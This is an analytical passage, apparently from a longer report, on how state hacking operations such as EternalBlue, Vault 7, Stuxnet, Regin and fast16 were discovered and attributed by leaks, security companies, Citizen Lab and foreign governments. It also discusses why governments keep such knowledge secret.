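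The public learned of these findings through the prosecution. The government used excerpts as evidence at Schulte's first trial in early 2020. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department and publicised it that June. His office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* quotes his complaint that Congress had exempted the intelligence agencies from federal cybersecurity rules because it expected them to do better than the rules required.

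| | Shadow Brokers | Vault 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools made or first used | EternalBlue by about 2012, others by 2013 | Files date from 2013 to 2016 |
| Tools taken | Unknown, probably between mid-2013 and August 2016 | 20 April 2016 |
| Agency noticed | Unknown, but before March 2017 for EternalBlue | 7 March 2017 |
| Public learned | August 2016 to April 2017 | 7 March 2017 |

*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, uses the leaked files to date one of the main sets of tools in the April 2017 release to mid-2013. Nobody can have taken that set much earlier, so the thief may have held it for almost four years before publishing it.

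The public learned of EternalBlue about five years after the NSA began using it, and of the tools in the Vault 7 files after roughly one to four years. These delays are shorter than the 25 years for Crypto AG, but they are weak evidence that whole programmes now come to light sooner. A tool is only one part of a hacking programme, and Snowden's documents had already shown in 2013 that the NSA broke into foreign computers on a large scale. Software also goes out of date, so the files on a development network will mostly be recent.

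### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It let attackers run code on any vulnerable machine they could reach, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. A program built around it could therefore spread from computer to computer on its own.

NSA staff understood early on how powerful and dangerous their Windows exploit was. They marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it got out, Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in a Washington Post article covered by Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017). Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. A former employee quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* feared that a target might discover the exploit and turn it on the Defense Department. But it produced extraordinary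 intelligence, and the agency kept using it for more than five years, according to the Post's reporting quoted in NextDraft's *Blue Hauls*.

Once the NSA knew that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* reports that the agency did not tell the outside world how serious the flaw was. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, when many organisations had still not installed the fix.

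On 12 May criminals or state hackers released WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread using EternalBlue, reached at least 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya followed on 27 June, beginning in Ukraine. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars, while Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's in the hundreds of millions. PROFMEX's *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities* cites a 2019 New York Times report that state hackers from North Korea, Russia and China had all picked up EternalBlue.

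Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed the government for stockpiling flaws that it could not keep safe, and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). In the NSA's defence, EternalBlue had given it five years of valuable intelligence, and Microsoft's fix was available two months before WannaCry. But the agency could not promise to keep the exploit secret or to find out about a theft in time. In November 2017 the White House published the rules officials use to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret.

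WikiLeaks caused less harm to bystanders because it released mostly manuals and little code. It is harder to say how much it harmed the CIA. The Department of Justice put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and quoted a former CIA official who called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor". Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020) reprints a Washington Post report that the agency had to shut down some operations. But Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) calls the leaks largely inconsequential, because most of the documents were instructions for old hacking tools. The official account is plausible even if prosecutors had a reason to stress the damage, because a manual for an old tool may help a government recognise that the CIA has been inside its network, even if it has little value to a new attacker.

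### Capabilities without targets

The two collections describe in detail what the agencies could do. TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump* counts nearly 9,000 documents and files in the CIA leak, covering Windows, Apple and Android devices and other widely used software. They explain how the agency broke into smart televisions and give the simple command that let it control certain Cisco network switches. The NSA files contained many programs with code names such as DANDERSPRITZ and ODDJOB, which researchers could run and take apart.

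The files contain far less about whom the agencies hacked, who approved it and whether it was legal. For the CIA's files, at least, this is because Schulte copied a network on which programmers built tools. Programmers need source code and manuals, but not the legal advice behind an operation or a list of everyone whose phone it reached.

The Shadow Brokers' release of 14 April included evidence that the NSA had broken into the systems several banks used for SWIFT, the international payment network. A CyberScoop headline from that week reported successful hacks of Russian and Iranian targets. Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024) says that Vault 7 included purported orders to spy on the 2012 French presidential election. But WikiLeaks published those orders in February 2017, before the releases that prosecutors attribute to Schulte,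 so they may have come from someone else.

Even these documents are poor evidence of misuse, because American law generally allows the agencies to spy on foreign banks and politicians. Neither leak contained anything as revealing about targets and legal authority as the Verizon order. An exploit works the same way against a terrorist suspect and a domestic opponent, so the code cannot be used to work out which of them an agency targeted. Public debate after both leaks was mainly about whether agencies should hoard software flaws and how well they guarded them.

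The same limit would apply to a stolen copy of a government's AI model. Researchers could test what the model could do, but they probably couldn't tell from the model alone how officials had used it. Such thefts may become more common if AI systems can break into classified networks, but a thief who wanted to prove misuse would also have to take records of operations.

Leaked tools can still help expose operations indirectly, because researchers can compare them with malware found on victims' machines. The security company Symantec used Vault 7 to connect the CIA to a hacking group it called Longhorn and had followed since 2011, as Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) notes. The Shadow Brokers' files later helped researchers identify older malware known as fast16.

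### Buckeye, Jian and the rivals who had the tools first

The same kind of comparison showed that other hackers had obtained some of the NSA's tools long before the Shadow Brokers published them. In May 2019 Symantec reported on a group it called Buckeye, which had been spying since at least 2009, mainly on organisations in the United States. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an attack on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. The intruders used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an attacker hidden access to a Windows computer. An hour later they attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016 and released DoublePulsar in April 2017.

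Symantec does not name countries in such reports. Other researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members in November 2017.

It is not certain how Buckeye got the tool. Symantec thought the group had most likely recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tool from what it captured. Buckeye's version differed from the one that later leaked, and the group delivered it with an exploit it had partly written itself. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for managing such tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec considered a badly secured NSA server or a disloyal employee less likely. If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, the NSA exposed the tool by using it, and better security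 at headquarters would not have prevented that.

Itkin and Cohen found a second case while studying an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a different Chinese group, APT31. The exploit gave an intruder who was already on a Windows machine full control of it. It contained a table with room for many details about the victim's version of Windows, but used only three and left some of the others blank. This suggested that its developers had adapted somebody else's code. The researchers searched for other malware containing the same unusual table and found two files from the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. One was an NSA exploit, codenamed EpMe, for the same flaw.

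The dates show that APT31 copied EpMe, which existed by 2013. APT31 compiled its version, which the researchers named Jian, in October 2014. Because Jian drew on both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe, Itkin and Cohen concluded that the group had held the NSA's actual files and had not merely seen them in use. They could not establish how APT31 got them.

| Group | Earliest sign that it had the tool | Shadow Brokers' release | Researchers reveal the earlier use |
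|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye | March 2016 | April 2017, 1.0 year later | May 2019, 3.1 years later |
| APT31 | October 2014 | April 2017, 2.5 years later | February 2021, 6.3 years later |

Both gaps are minimums, since each group may have had the tools before the first trace that researchers found. The public would have waited longer, perhaps forever, if the Shadow Brokers had not published the files, because Symantec and Check Point would have had no originals to compare. They would have seen two capable hacking groups with good exploits and had little reason to link those exploits to the NSA.

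Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News he was surprised that Buckeye had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". The groups had a strong reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would have prompted Microsoft to fix the flaws they were using. Microsoft fixed the flaw APT31 was exploiting in March 2017, only after security staff at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had caught the exploit in use and reported it.

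## How security companies find and attribute state malware

Security companies earn money by studying the traces that hackers leave, and they have exposed state operations that no overseer or insider had disclosed. They have been much less willing to name the state responsible, and they look harder for some victims than for others.

### From a crashing computer to a suspect

Investigations often start with a malfunction. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, found Stuxnet while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept crashing. Stuxnet was malware designed to wreck the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Other investigations start with strange traffic on a network, or with a victim who hires specialists after a break-in. Researchers also search old files without waiting for an incident. Many use VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload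 a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus programs check it. The site keeps the files, so researchers can come back to them years later.

Once analysts have a sample, they look for features that other programs are unlikely to share, such as a misspelled phrase, a home-made encryption method or the address of a server. They search for these in their own archives, in VirusTotal and in the data that security software sends back from customers' computers. Customer data can show how many machines the hackers reached, in which countries and since when, but a company with few customers in a country sees little of what happens there. The data are also confidential. When Symantec described the victims of Longhorn, the group it had linked to Vault 7, a researcher refused to give details that might identify them, WRAL TechWire reported.

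Next, analysts decide which break-ins to attribute to the same group. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), an American company's report on Chinese hackers, compares this to linking burglaries by the evidence at each scene. A tool that anyone can download is weak evidence of who used it. A custom program that nobody has seen elsewhere is much stronger evidence, though usually not enough alone. Each company groups break-ins separately and invents its own names for the attackers, which makes the companies' reports hard to combine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists seven names for the group in Mandiant's report.

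The last step is to link the group to a government. Analysts look at the language in the code, where the hackers log in from, their working hours and whom they target. Leaked documents help most, when there are any. Every other clue can mislead. Hackers can change the dates in a file, rent servers abroad or reuse somebody else's code, as Buckeye did with the NSA's. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained features planted to make it look North Korean, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Targets are harder to fake, because spies have to target whoever holds the information they want, but several states may want the same information.

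### Mandiant's case against Unit 61398

On 19 February 2013 Mandiant published a report accusing a specific unit of the Chinese army of hacking 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced the report and described the group as one of dozens the company was tracking. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time. APT1 stayed for 356 days on average, and in one case for almost five years. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single victim in ten months.

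Mandiant could build its case because it had been responding to break-ins since 2004 and had watched the hackers at work. The hackers reached their victims through other people's hacked computers. Over two years, Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins to these computers from 832 internet addresses. All but 15 of the addresses were in China, and in 97 percent of the sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The hackers used a second set of 614 addresses to relay their traffic, and almost all of these were on four networks in Shanghai. Two of those networks served the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 had its headquarters.

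The hackers also made personal mistakes. China's censors block Facebook and Twitter, so some of the hackers logged in to their own accounts from the machines they used for attacks. A hacker who called himself UglyGorilla asked a professor on a military website in January 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". He registered an internet domain for the group that October and later signed his malware. A security forum's user list, leaked by other hackers in 2011, linked his name and email address to one of the Shanghai networks. Another hacker often used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant read as shorthand for second bureau, third division, first section. Unit 61398 was the second bureau of its department.

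Mandiant then compared the group with descriptions of the unit from Chinese documents and outside researchers. The unit worked on hacking, recruited people with good English, had room for hundreds or thousands of staff and had received special fibre-optic lines from China Telecom. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398. The only alternative it could think of was another large, secret group of Chinese speakers doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

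China's defence ministry replied that hackers hijack internet addresses all the time. That is true, but it doesn't explain the keyboards, the Shanghai phone number that one hacker used or the years of consistent behaviour. Jeffrey Carr, an American security consultant, made the better objection that Mandiant had not seriously tested other explanations. The technical evidence led to networks serving a district of about five million people, and Mandiant inferred the link to one building. In May 2014, however, American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit and identified UglyGorilla as one of them, Wang Dong, the name Mandiant had found. None of the five has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

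The report also explains why companies often keep such knowledge to themselves. Publication would tell the hackers which tools and servers to abandon, making them harder to follow. Mandiant's normal policy was not to publish, and in 2010 it had written that it could not determine how far the Chinese government was involved. It published this time because it thought observers would keep dismissing the attacks as ordinary crime until somebody connected them to a state. It also released more than 3,000 technical indicators so that other organisations could check their own networks.

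### Six operations that companies did not attribute

Mandiant was unusual in naming a government. In six well-known cases since linked to the United States or its allies, the companies that published the technical evidence left it to others to name a government.

Stuxnet became public in July 2010, a few weeks after VirusBlokAda found it. Symantec later traced an early version to November 2007. Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a Dutch mole had installed it in Iran that autumn. The article says it came to light only because it spread to machines outside the enrichment plant and crashed them. Within months, researchers worked out what it did to the centrifuges. Attribution took until June 2012, when *The New York Times* reported, based on interviews with officials, that Stuxnet was part of an American and Israeli operation called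 Olympic Games. Neither government has formally acknowledged it.

Flame was a large spying program that could record conversations through a computer's microphone. Kaspersky, a Russian company, found it in 2012 while investigating other malware for a UN agency, which wanted to know what was deleting files in Iran. Kaspersky, a university laboratory in Budapest called CrySyS and Iran's computer emergency team all published findings on Flame on 28 May. Three weeks later *The Washington Post* cited officials who said that the United States and Israel had developed it. Flame's start date is uncertain. Kaspersky first put it at March 2010, but CrySyS found that a file with the same unusual name as one of Flame's had turned up in December 2007.

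Companies can know part of a story for years before anyone publishes it, as they did with Regin, another spying program. The Finnish company F-Secure found it in early 2009 on a customer's server that kept crashing. Microsoft's antivirus software could detect some of it by 2011. Symantec published the first full description in November 2014 and said only that a state was probably behind it. A day later *The Intercept* reported that American and British agencies had used Regin against the Belgian telephone company Belgacom and the European Union. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published a piece of NSA malware from Snowden's archive, and Kaspersky found that it matched a component of Regin.

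Kaspersky found the Equation Group, whose tools the Shadow Brokers later published, while researching Regin. In February 2015 it described the group, traced its activity back to 2001 and perhaps 1996, and counted more than 500 victims. Some of the group's malware could rewrite the built-in software of hard disks and so survive after the disks were erased. Kaspersky pointed out similarities with Stuxnet but did not name the NSA. Reuters named the agency after a former NSA employee confirmed that Kaspersky's analysis was correct.

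Symantec's *Longhorn* describes a group active since at least 2011, with some signs of activity from 2007. The company first noticed the group in 2014, when a target received a Word document containing an unknown exploit, and eventually counted 40 targets in 16 countries. The hackers worked Monday to Friday, and timestamps in their files suggested a time zone in the Americas. They abbreviated the days of the week as MTWRFSU in their code, as North American universities do, and used SCOOBYSNACK as a code word. Symantec had already concluded from such clues that the group came from an English-speaking country in North America when WikiLeaks released the CIA's files, but it published its report only afterwards, in April 2017.

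Those files contained a development diary for a program called Fluxwire. When the diary recorded a new feature or a change in the software used to build the program, Symantec's samples of a Longhorn tool showed the same change, often on the same date. Symantec wrote that there was little doubt the leaked documents and the attacks were the work of one group, but it did not name the CIA. Reuters did so the same day, in a story Fortune carried as *Symantec Connects Cyber Attacks to CIA-Linked Hacking Tools* (2017), and a Bleeping Computer headline listed by Malpedia reads "Longhorn Cyber-Espionage Group Is Actually the CIA".

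In Operation Triangulation, the security company Kaspersky was itself a victim. Early in 2023 it noticed odd traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi and found that hackers had broken into the phones of several dozen employees. The attack arrived as an invisible message and required no action from the phone's owner. The oldest traces dated from 2019. When Kaspersky published its findings on 1 June, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, accused the NSA of carrying out the attack with Apple's help. Apple denied helping, and the FSB offered no technical evidence. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible.

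| Operation | First known activity | Researchers noticed | Published | Years from start | Who named the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | 2006 | Not stated | February 2013 | about 7 | Mandiant |
| Stuxnet | November 2007 | June 2010 | July 2010 | 2.7 | *The New York Times*, from officials |
| Flame | December 2007 | 2012 | May 2012 | 4.5 | *The Washington Post*, from officials |
| Regin | 2008 | 2009 | November 2014 | about 6 | The Intercept |
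| Equation Group | 2001 | 2014 | February 2015 | about 14 | Reuters, from a former NSA employee |
| Longhorn | 2011 | 2014 | April 2017 | about 6 | Reuters and other press |
| Triangulation | 2019 | Early 2023 | June 2023 | about 4 | Russia's FSB |

The true delays may be longer than the table shows, since weaker evidence suggests that the Equation Group began in 1996 and Longhorn in 2007. The last column depends heavily on other exposure routes. Officials and former employees talked to reporters about three of the operations, and stolen or leaked documents helped settle Regin and Longhorn. Without such help, the state can stay unnamed indefinitely. In August 2016 Symantec described a group called Strider that had spied on targets in Russia, China, Sweden and Belgium. The company thought it might be a state but declined to guess which one (Fortune, 2016), and the public still has no confirmed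 answer. A Symantec manager said at the time that the industry found no more than one or two new spying programs of this kind a year.

### fast16

The longest delay of this kind belongs to a sabotage program from 2005, whose purpose researchers understood only in 2026.

The name fast16 became public before the software it referred to. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool called Territorial Dispute, which helped the agency's hackers recognise other states' malware on a machine they had just broken into. One of its files listed drivers, components that run deep inside Windows, with advice on whether to treat each as friendly or to pull back. The advice for a driver called fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Boldizsár Bencsáth of CrySyS studied the list, but the leak did not include the driver.

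That October somebody uploaded a file called svcmgmt.exe to VirusTotal, according to Zetter, who speculates that it may have been someone from the Shadow Brokers. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, now at the American security company SentinelOne, found the file in 2019 while looking for early Windows malware that contained Lua, a small programming language that Flame and several other advanced spying programs used. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) explains that the programmers had left a file path ending in "fast16.pdb" in the code, which connected the upload to the leaked list. The driver was hidden inside the main program. Its creation date was 19 July 2005, and the main program's was 30 August 2005.

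For seven more years nobody worked out what the driver did. Greenberg's *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that most of the few researchers who looked at it took it for a rootkit, a program that hides other malware. Early in 2026 Vitaly Kamluk, who was working with SentinelOne, examined it to compare his skill with that of AI tools. Five leading tools also classified it as a rootkit, but Kamluk found its real purpose himself. Zetter gives AI a larger role, writing that the two researchers turned to it after failing to decipher the code. SentinelOne published its analysis on 23 April 2026, more than twenty years after the programmers built the file.

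The fast16 driver sits between Windows and the disk. When a program starts, the driver inspects it as Windows reads it into memory. If the program was built with a particular Intel tool, the driver compares its code with 101 patterns and, where the right ones match, changes the instructions in memory. The file on the disk stays unchanged, so checking it would find nothing wrong.

SentinelOne was not certain which programs the patterns were meant to match, but it proposed three, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a match, added a similar program called AUTODYN and explained what the changes were for. The malware acts only when the user is simulating high explosives and the simulated material reaches a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30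 only under the kind of shock that sets off a nuclear bomb.

From that point fast16 lowers some of the results. In one version for LS-DYNA, it gradually reduces the stress values, which represent the pressure in the uranium, from their true level at a density of 30 to 1 percent of that level at 60. If the reduction is linear, an engineer would see about 97 percent of the true value at a density of 31 and 90 percent at 33. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that errors of 1 to 5 percent would probably not have looked unusual. The malware also copied itself to other machines on the network, so that an engineer who repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer would get the same wrong answer.

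How the engineers interpreted these results is less clear. Zetter reports that the aim was to convince them that successful designs had failed. When Symantec's researchers ran the altered software, the material appeared more compressed than it should have been, but their report leaves open whether users would have seen false failures, false successes or nonsense. The engineers may have suspected their software. fast16 has separate rules for up to ten versions of the programs, and the attackers seem to have added rules for at least one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec thinks that the engineers may have gone back to the old version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. If so, the attackers had a source who told them what the engineers were using.

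Neither company names a state. The leaked list is the best clue, because it shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and wanted its staff to leave it alone. The malware could therefore be American or an ally's. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it "probably US in origin", and SecurityWeek wrote that SentinelOne had found evidence of possible American development, which goes further than SentinelOne's own report. Iran is the most likely target, since its scientists used both simulation programs and the dates match a tense period in the dispute over its nuclear work. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain of it, but Albright, whom she quotes, says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Researchers have found only one copy of fast16, and no victim has come forward.

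Two design choices probably helped fast16 stay hidden. It checked each computer for 18 security products and did not install itself if it found one, so it avoided the machines most likely to report it. It was also built to stay inside the victim's network, whereas Stuxnet got out. The file then sat on VirusTotal for more than eight years, and even when SentinelOne published its findings, only one antivirus program classed it as malicious. SentinelOne suspects that other important tools are sitting unrecognised in such collections.

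### Victims who cannot pay

Security companies' choices about what to investigate and publish affect what the public learns. In *A tale of two cybers* (2020), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay argue that free public reports are mainly advertising for paid services, so companies prefer to write about new techniques, famous hackers and victims who might become customers. Human rights groups, journalists and exiles are seldom potential customers. In 2015, Guerrero-Saade, then at Kaspersky, described the purpose of public reports as a "PR-coup" that attracts customers and earns respect.

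To test this, the three researchers collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018 on hacking aimed at particular victims. Companies wrote 629 of them and independent research centres wrote 71. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13 percent, discussed attacks on civil society, and 22 made such attacks their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments for breaking into phones and computers, and two of those mentioned civil society.

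When companies linked attacks on civil society to a government, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Companies reported no attacks on civil society in South or Central America, while the independent centres found six there.

Nobody knows what share of all hacking is aimed at civil society, so a low percentage does not prove bias. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at individual hacking groups. In 2016 the security company SecureWorks found that activists, journalists and others like them made up 36 percent of the targets in one campaign by APT28, a Russian military hacking group. But only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. In another case, a company listed a web address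 containing the word "tibetnews" among a group's tools but described the group as interested in government, health care, transport and technology.

The case studies support the argument better than the totals do, but there are only three, all chosen from the work of Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs. The researchers acknowledge that independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society, and that the study's data cannot establish why companies leave attacks out. The study ends in 2018, before spyware became a much bigger news story.

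The most worrying finding for the detection of misuse may be how little an attack on civil society can cost. One phishing campaign that tricked Tibetan activists into revealing their passwords cost an estimated $1,000. Security companies would have had little technical difficulty finding it, but none reported on it until the attackers had improved their methods. Such attacks also reach people in democracies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot* found that the United States had the second-largest share of reported attacks on civil society groups, after China.

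### Whether companies spare their own governments

Neither set of reports in *A tale of two cybers* attributes an attack on civil society to the United States or Britain. Those governments may rarely carry out such attacks, or researchers may not find them, or may not publish what they find.

Some security companies have said that they kept quiet about Western operations. After Symantec published its report on Regin, Ronald Prins, whose Dutch company Fox-IT had helped clean up Belgacom's network, told Mashable that the company had not wanted to interfere with NSA or GCHQ operations. F-Secure said its customers had asked it not to discuss what it had found on their networks. Either reason, or neither, might explain why Symantec said nothing publicly about Longhorn for three years while it protected its customers against the malware.

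Google faced the problem in 2020, when its researchers discovered a group using eleven previously unknown flaws to break into iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. The group hacked websites and waited for its targets to visit them. Google got the flaws fixed and described the techniques in blog posts in January and March 2021, but didn't say who the hackers or their targets were. *MIT Technology Review* then reported that the hackers worked for a Western government and that Google had stopped a counter-terrorism operation they were running. Some Google employees thought the company should have left such an operation alone. Others replied that it had to protect its users, and that criminals or hostile states might find the same flaws.

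Google shut down the operation but did not name the government behind it, which has apparently never been publicly identified. Users who read the blog posts would have learned to install an update, but not who was spying on whom. There is no sign that this operation was misuse, and Google may have had good reasons to withhold the name, but the same silence would also hide an unlawful operation.

Companies from rival countries are less discreet. In March 2018 Kaspersky published a report on Slingshot, spyware that had infected about 100 computers since 2012, mostly in Africa and the Middle East. American officials told CyberScoop that the US military had been using it to track members of Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Kaspersky has also exposed Russian-speaking hacking groups, so it does not decide what to publish purely on national lines. American companies published much of the technical evidence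 on Stuxnet, Regin and Longhorn. As long as companies from several countries see the same victims, one company's silence does not prevent the others from publishing.

That protection depends on foreign companies having customers where the hacking takes place. In June 2024 the American government banned the sale of Kaspersky's products in the United States because it feared Russian influence over the company. The fear may well be justified, but the ban also removed from the American market a company that had little reason to protect American agencies and could have noticed if they hacked Americans.

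### Citizen Lab and the phones of dissidents

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigates on behalf of people who cannot afford to hire a security company. It became well known in 2009 for uncovering GhostNet, a Chinese spying network. It found the network while examining the computers of Tibetan exiles, then traced it to victims in 103 countries. According to *A tale of two cybers*, companies soon copied Citizen Lab's methods but did not share its interest in activists.

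The group mostly works in two ways. It scans the internet for servers that respond in ways typical of a particular spyware product, which shows roughly where government customers are operating. It found spyware infrastructure this way in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018. It also examines the phones of people who suspect they are under surveillance. On 1 October 2018 it reported that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. A day later Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who had been exchanging private messages with Abdulaziz.

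Citizen Lab has also exposed spying by a democracy on its own people. In April 2022 it reported that hackers had targeted at least 65 Catalans with commercial spyware, most of them between 2017 and 2020. The targets included members of the European Parliament, lawyers and every Catalan president since 2010. The investigation grew out of WhatsApp's 2019 warnings to users about an attack on its service. Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence pointing to Spanish authorities but did not definitively blame them. Within three weeks the head of Spain's intelligence service told a closed parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 of the targets with a judge's approval. The government dismissed her a few days later.

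In Spain the head of the service gave the confirmation herself, whereas for Stuxnet and Flame it came from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. It probably helped that the victims included politicians who could demand answers in parliament. But a judge already knew about part of the spying, and it isn't clear who hacked the other 47 people. The number of victims also doesn't show how much of the spying was unlawful.

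Citizen Lab is small and relies on victims who suspect something and agree to hand over their phones. Commercial spyware may be easier for it to investigate than a government's own tools, because many states use the same product and traces from one victim's phone can help identify the next victim in another country. An agency that builds its own malware and uses it on a few people leaves investigators far less to compare.

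### Interception that never touches a device

All of these methods need something that the hackers put on a device or sent to it. An agency that copies messages as they pass through a cable, or orders a company to hand over its records, does not have to touch the customer's device. SHAMROCK, the bulk collection of phone records, PRISM and the AT&T splitter that fed Room 641A in San Francisco all worked this way, so a security company could not have found them by examining customers' computers.

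## Rival and partner governments that knew first

A foreign intelligence service can discover programmes that leave no trace on a customer's device, because it can recruit a spy inside the agency that runs them. A partner service may know about them because it takes part. But governments that learn of such programmes usually say nothing in public, sometimes for decades.

### Why governments keep quiet

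A government that publishes what it knows often reveals how it found out, and the target can then arrest the spy or stop using the tapped telephone line. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), which studies breaches of international rules, such as hidden nuclear plants and war crimes. A government can gain a lot by proving that a rival broke the rules (the incrimination benefit), but the rival, or anyone else the government is watching, may change its habits in response (the adaptation cost). The dilemma exists only when both are substantial. If the culprit is an ally, there may be no benefit, in which case the government keeps quiet.

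Disclosing intelligence can do severe harm. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. After President John F. Kennedy published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA's director concluded that the disclosures had damaged the agency's ability to collect intelligence. Kennedy presumably thought the benefit outweighed the harm, since the photographs helped him win support for making the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles.

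Governments sometimes try to publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson argue in a draft of the book's theory chapter that this seldom works, because the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome and outsiders suspect manipulation. Their Good Authority article *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* gives an example from 2019, when American officials accused Russia of secret nuclear tests but offered no evidence, and Russia called the charge "absolutely groundless". Even a video that appeared to show Iranians removing a mine from a damaged tanker left some American allies unconvinced.

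Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader. Carnegie and Carson's chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* uses new data on what governments told the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It finds that as the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is the more convincing result, because some states may have given up weapons programmes for other reasons. The agency went through major reforms after the 1991 Gulf War, just as the Cold War was ending.

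Even with a confidential channel, a government may have other reasons to stay silent. It may prefer to exploit what it knows, as Swiss intelligence did with Crypto AG's weakened machines and the Chinese group Buckeye did with the NSA's tools. It may also fear how others will react. By 1969 American intelligence had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and President Richard Nixon's administration helped keep this secret, partly so that other countries would not want their own. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

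Governments that spy in similar ways also risk embarrassment if they complain. Germany protested in October 2013 after reports, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In August 2014, German media reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had picked up calls by two American secretaries of state.

It is often hard to tell which motive for silence mattered most. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop it, but they kept the evidence secret. Carnegie and Carson use the case to illustrate the fear of exposing sources. American officials also worried in this period that publicising a programme they could not stop would encourage other states to start one.

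### The Berlin tunnel

In the mid-1950s the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, dug a tunnel from West Berlin into the Soviet sector to tap cables that the Soviet military used. According to the CIA's *Berlin Tunnel*, the tunnel was 1,476 feet long, and the two agencies began recording on 11 May 1955.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had known of the plan since January 1954. George Blake, an MI6 officer working for the KGB, had taken the minutes at a planning meeting and kept a carbon copy for his handlers. If the Soviets had blocked the tunnel or moved the cables, MI6 might have looked for a traitor among the few people who knew of the plan. Blake was extremely valuable to the KGB. Engelsberg Ideas' *Traitorous Blake motivated by Cold War convictions* credits him with betraying forty Western agents. The KGB therefore let the taps run, and apparently did not even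 warn the Soviet commanders whose conversations the West was recording.

The Soviet Union gave up a lot of information to protect Blake. The Spectator reports that Russian speakers in London had to transcribe 1,300 voice recordings a day, and that the agencies summarised about 90,000 translated messages and conversations in 1,750 reports.

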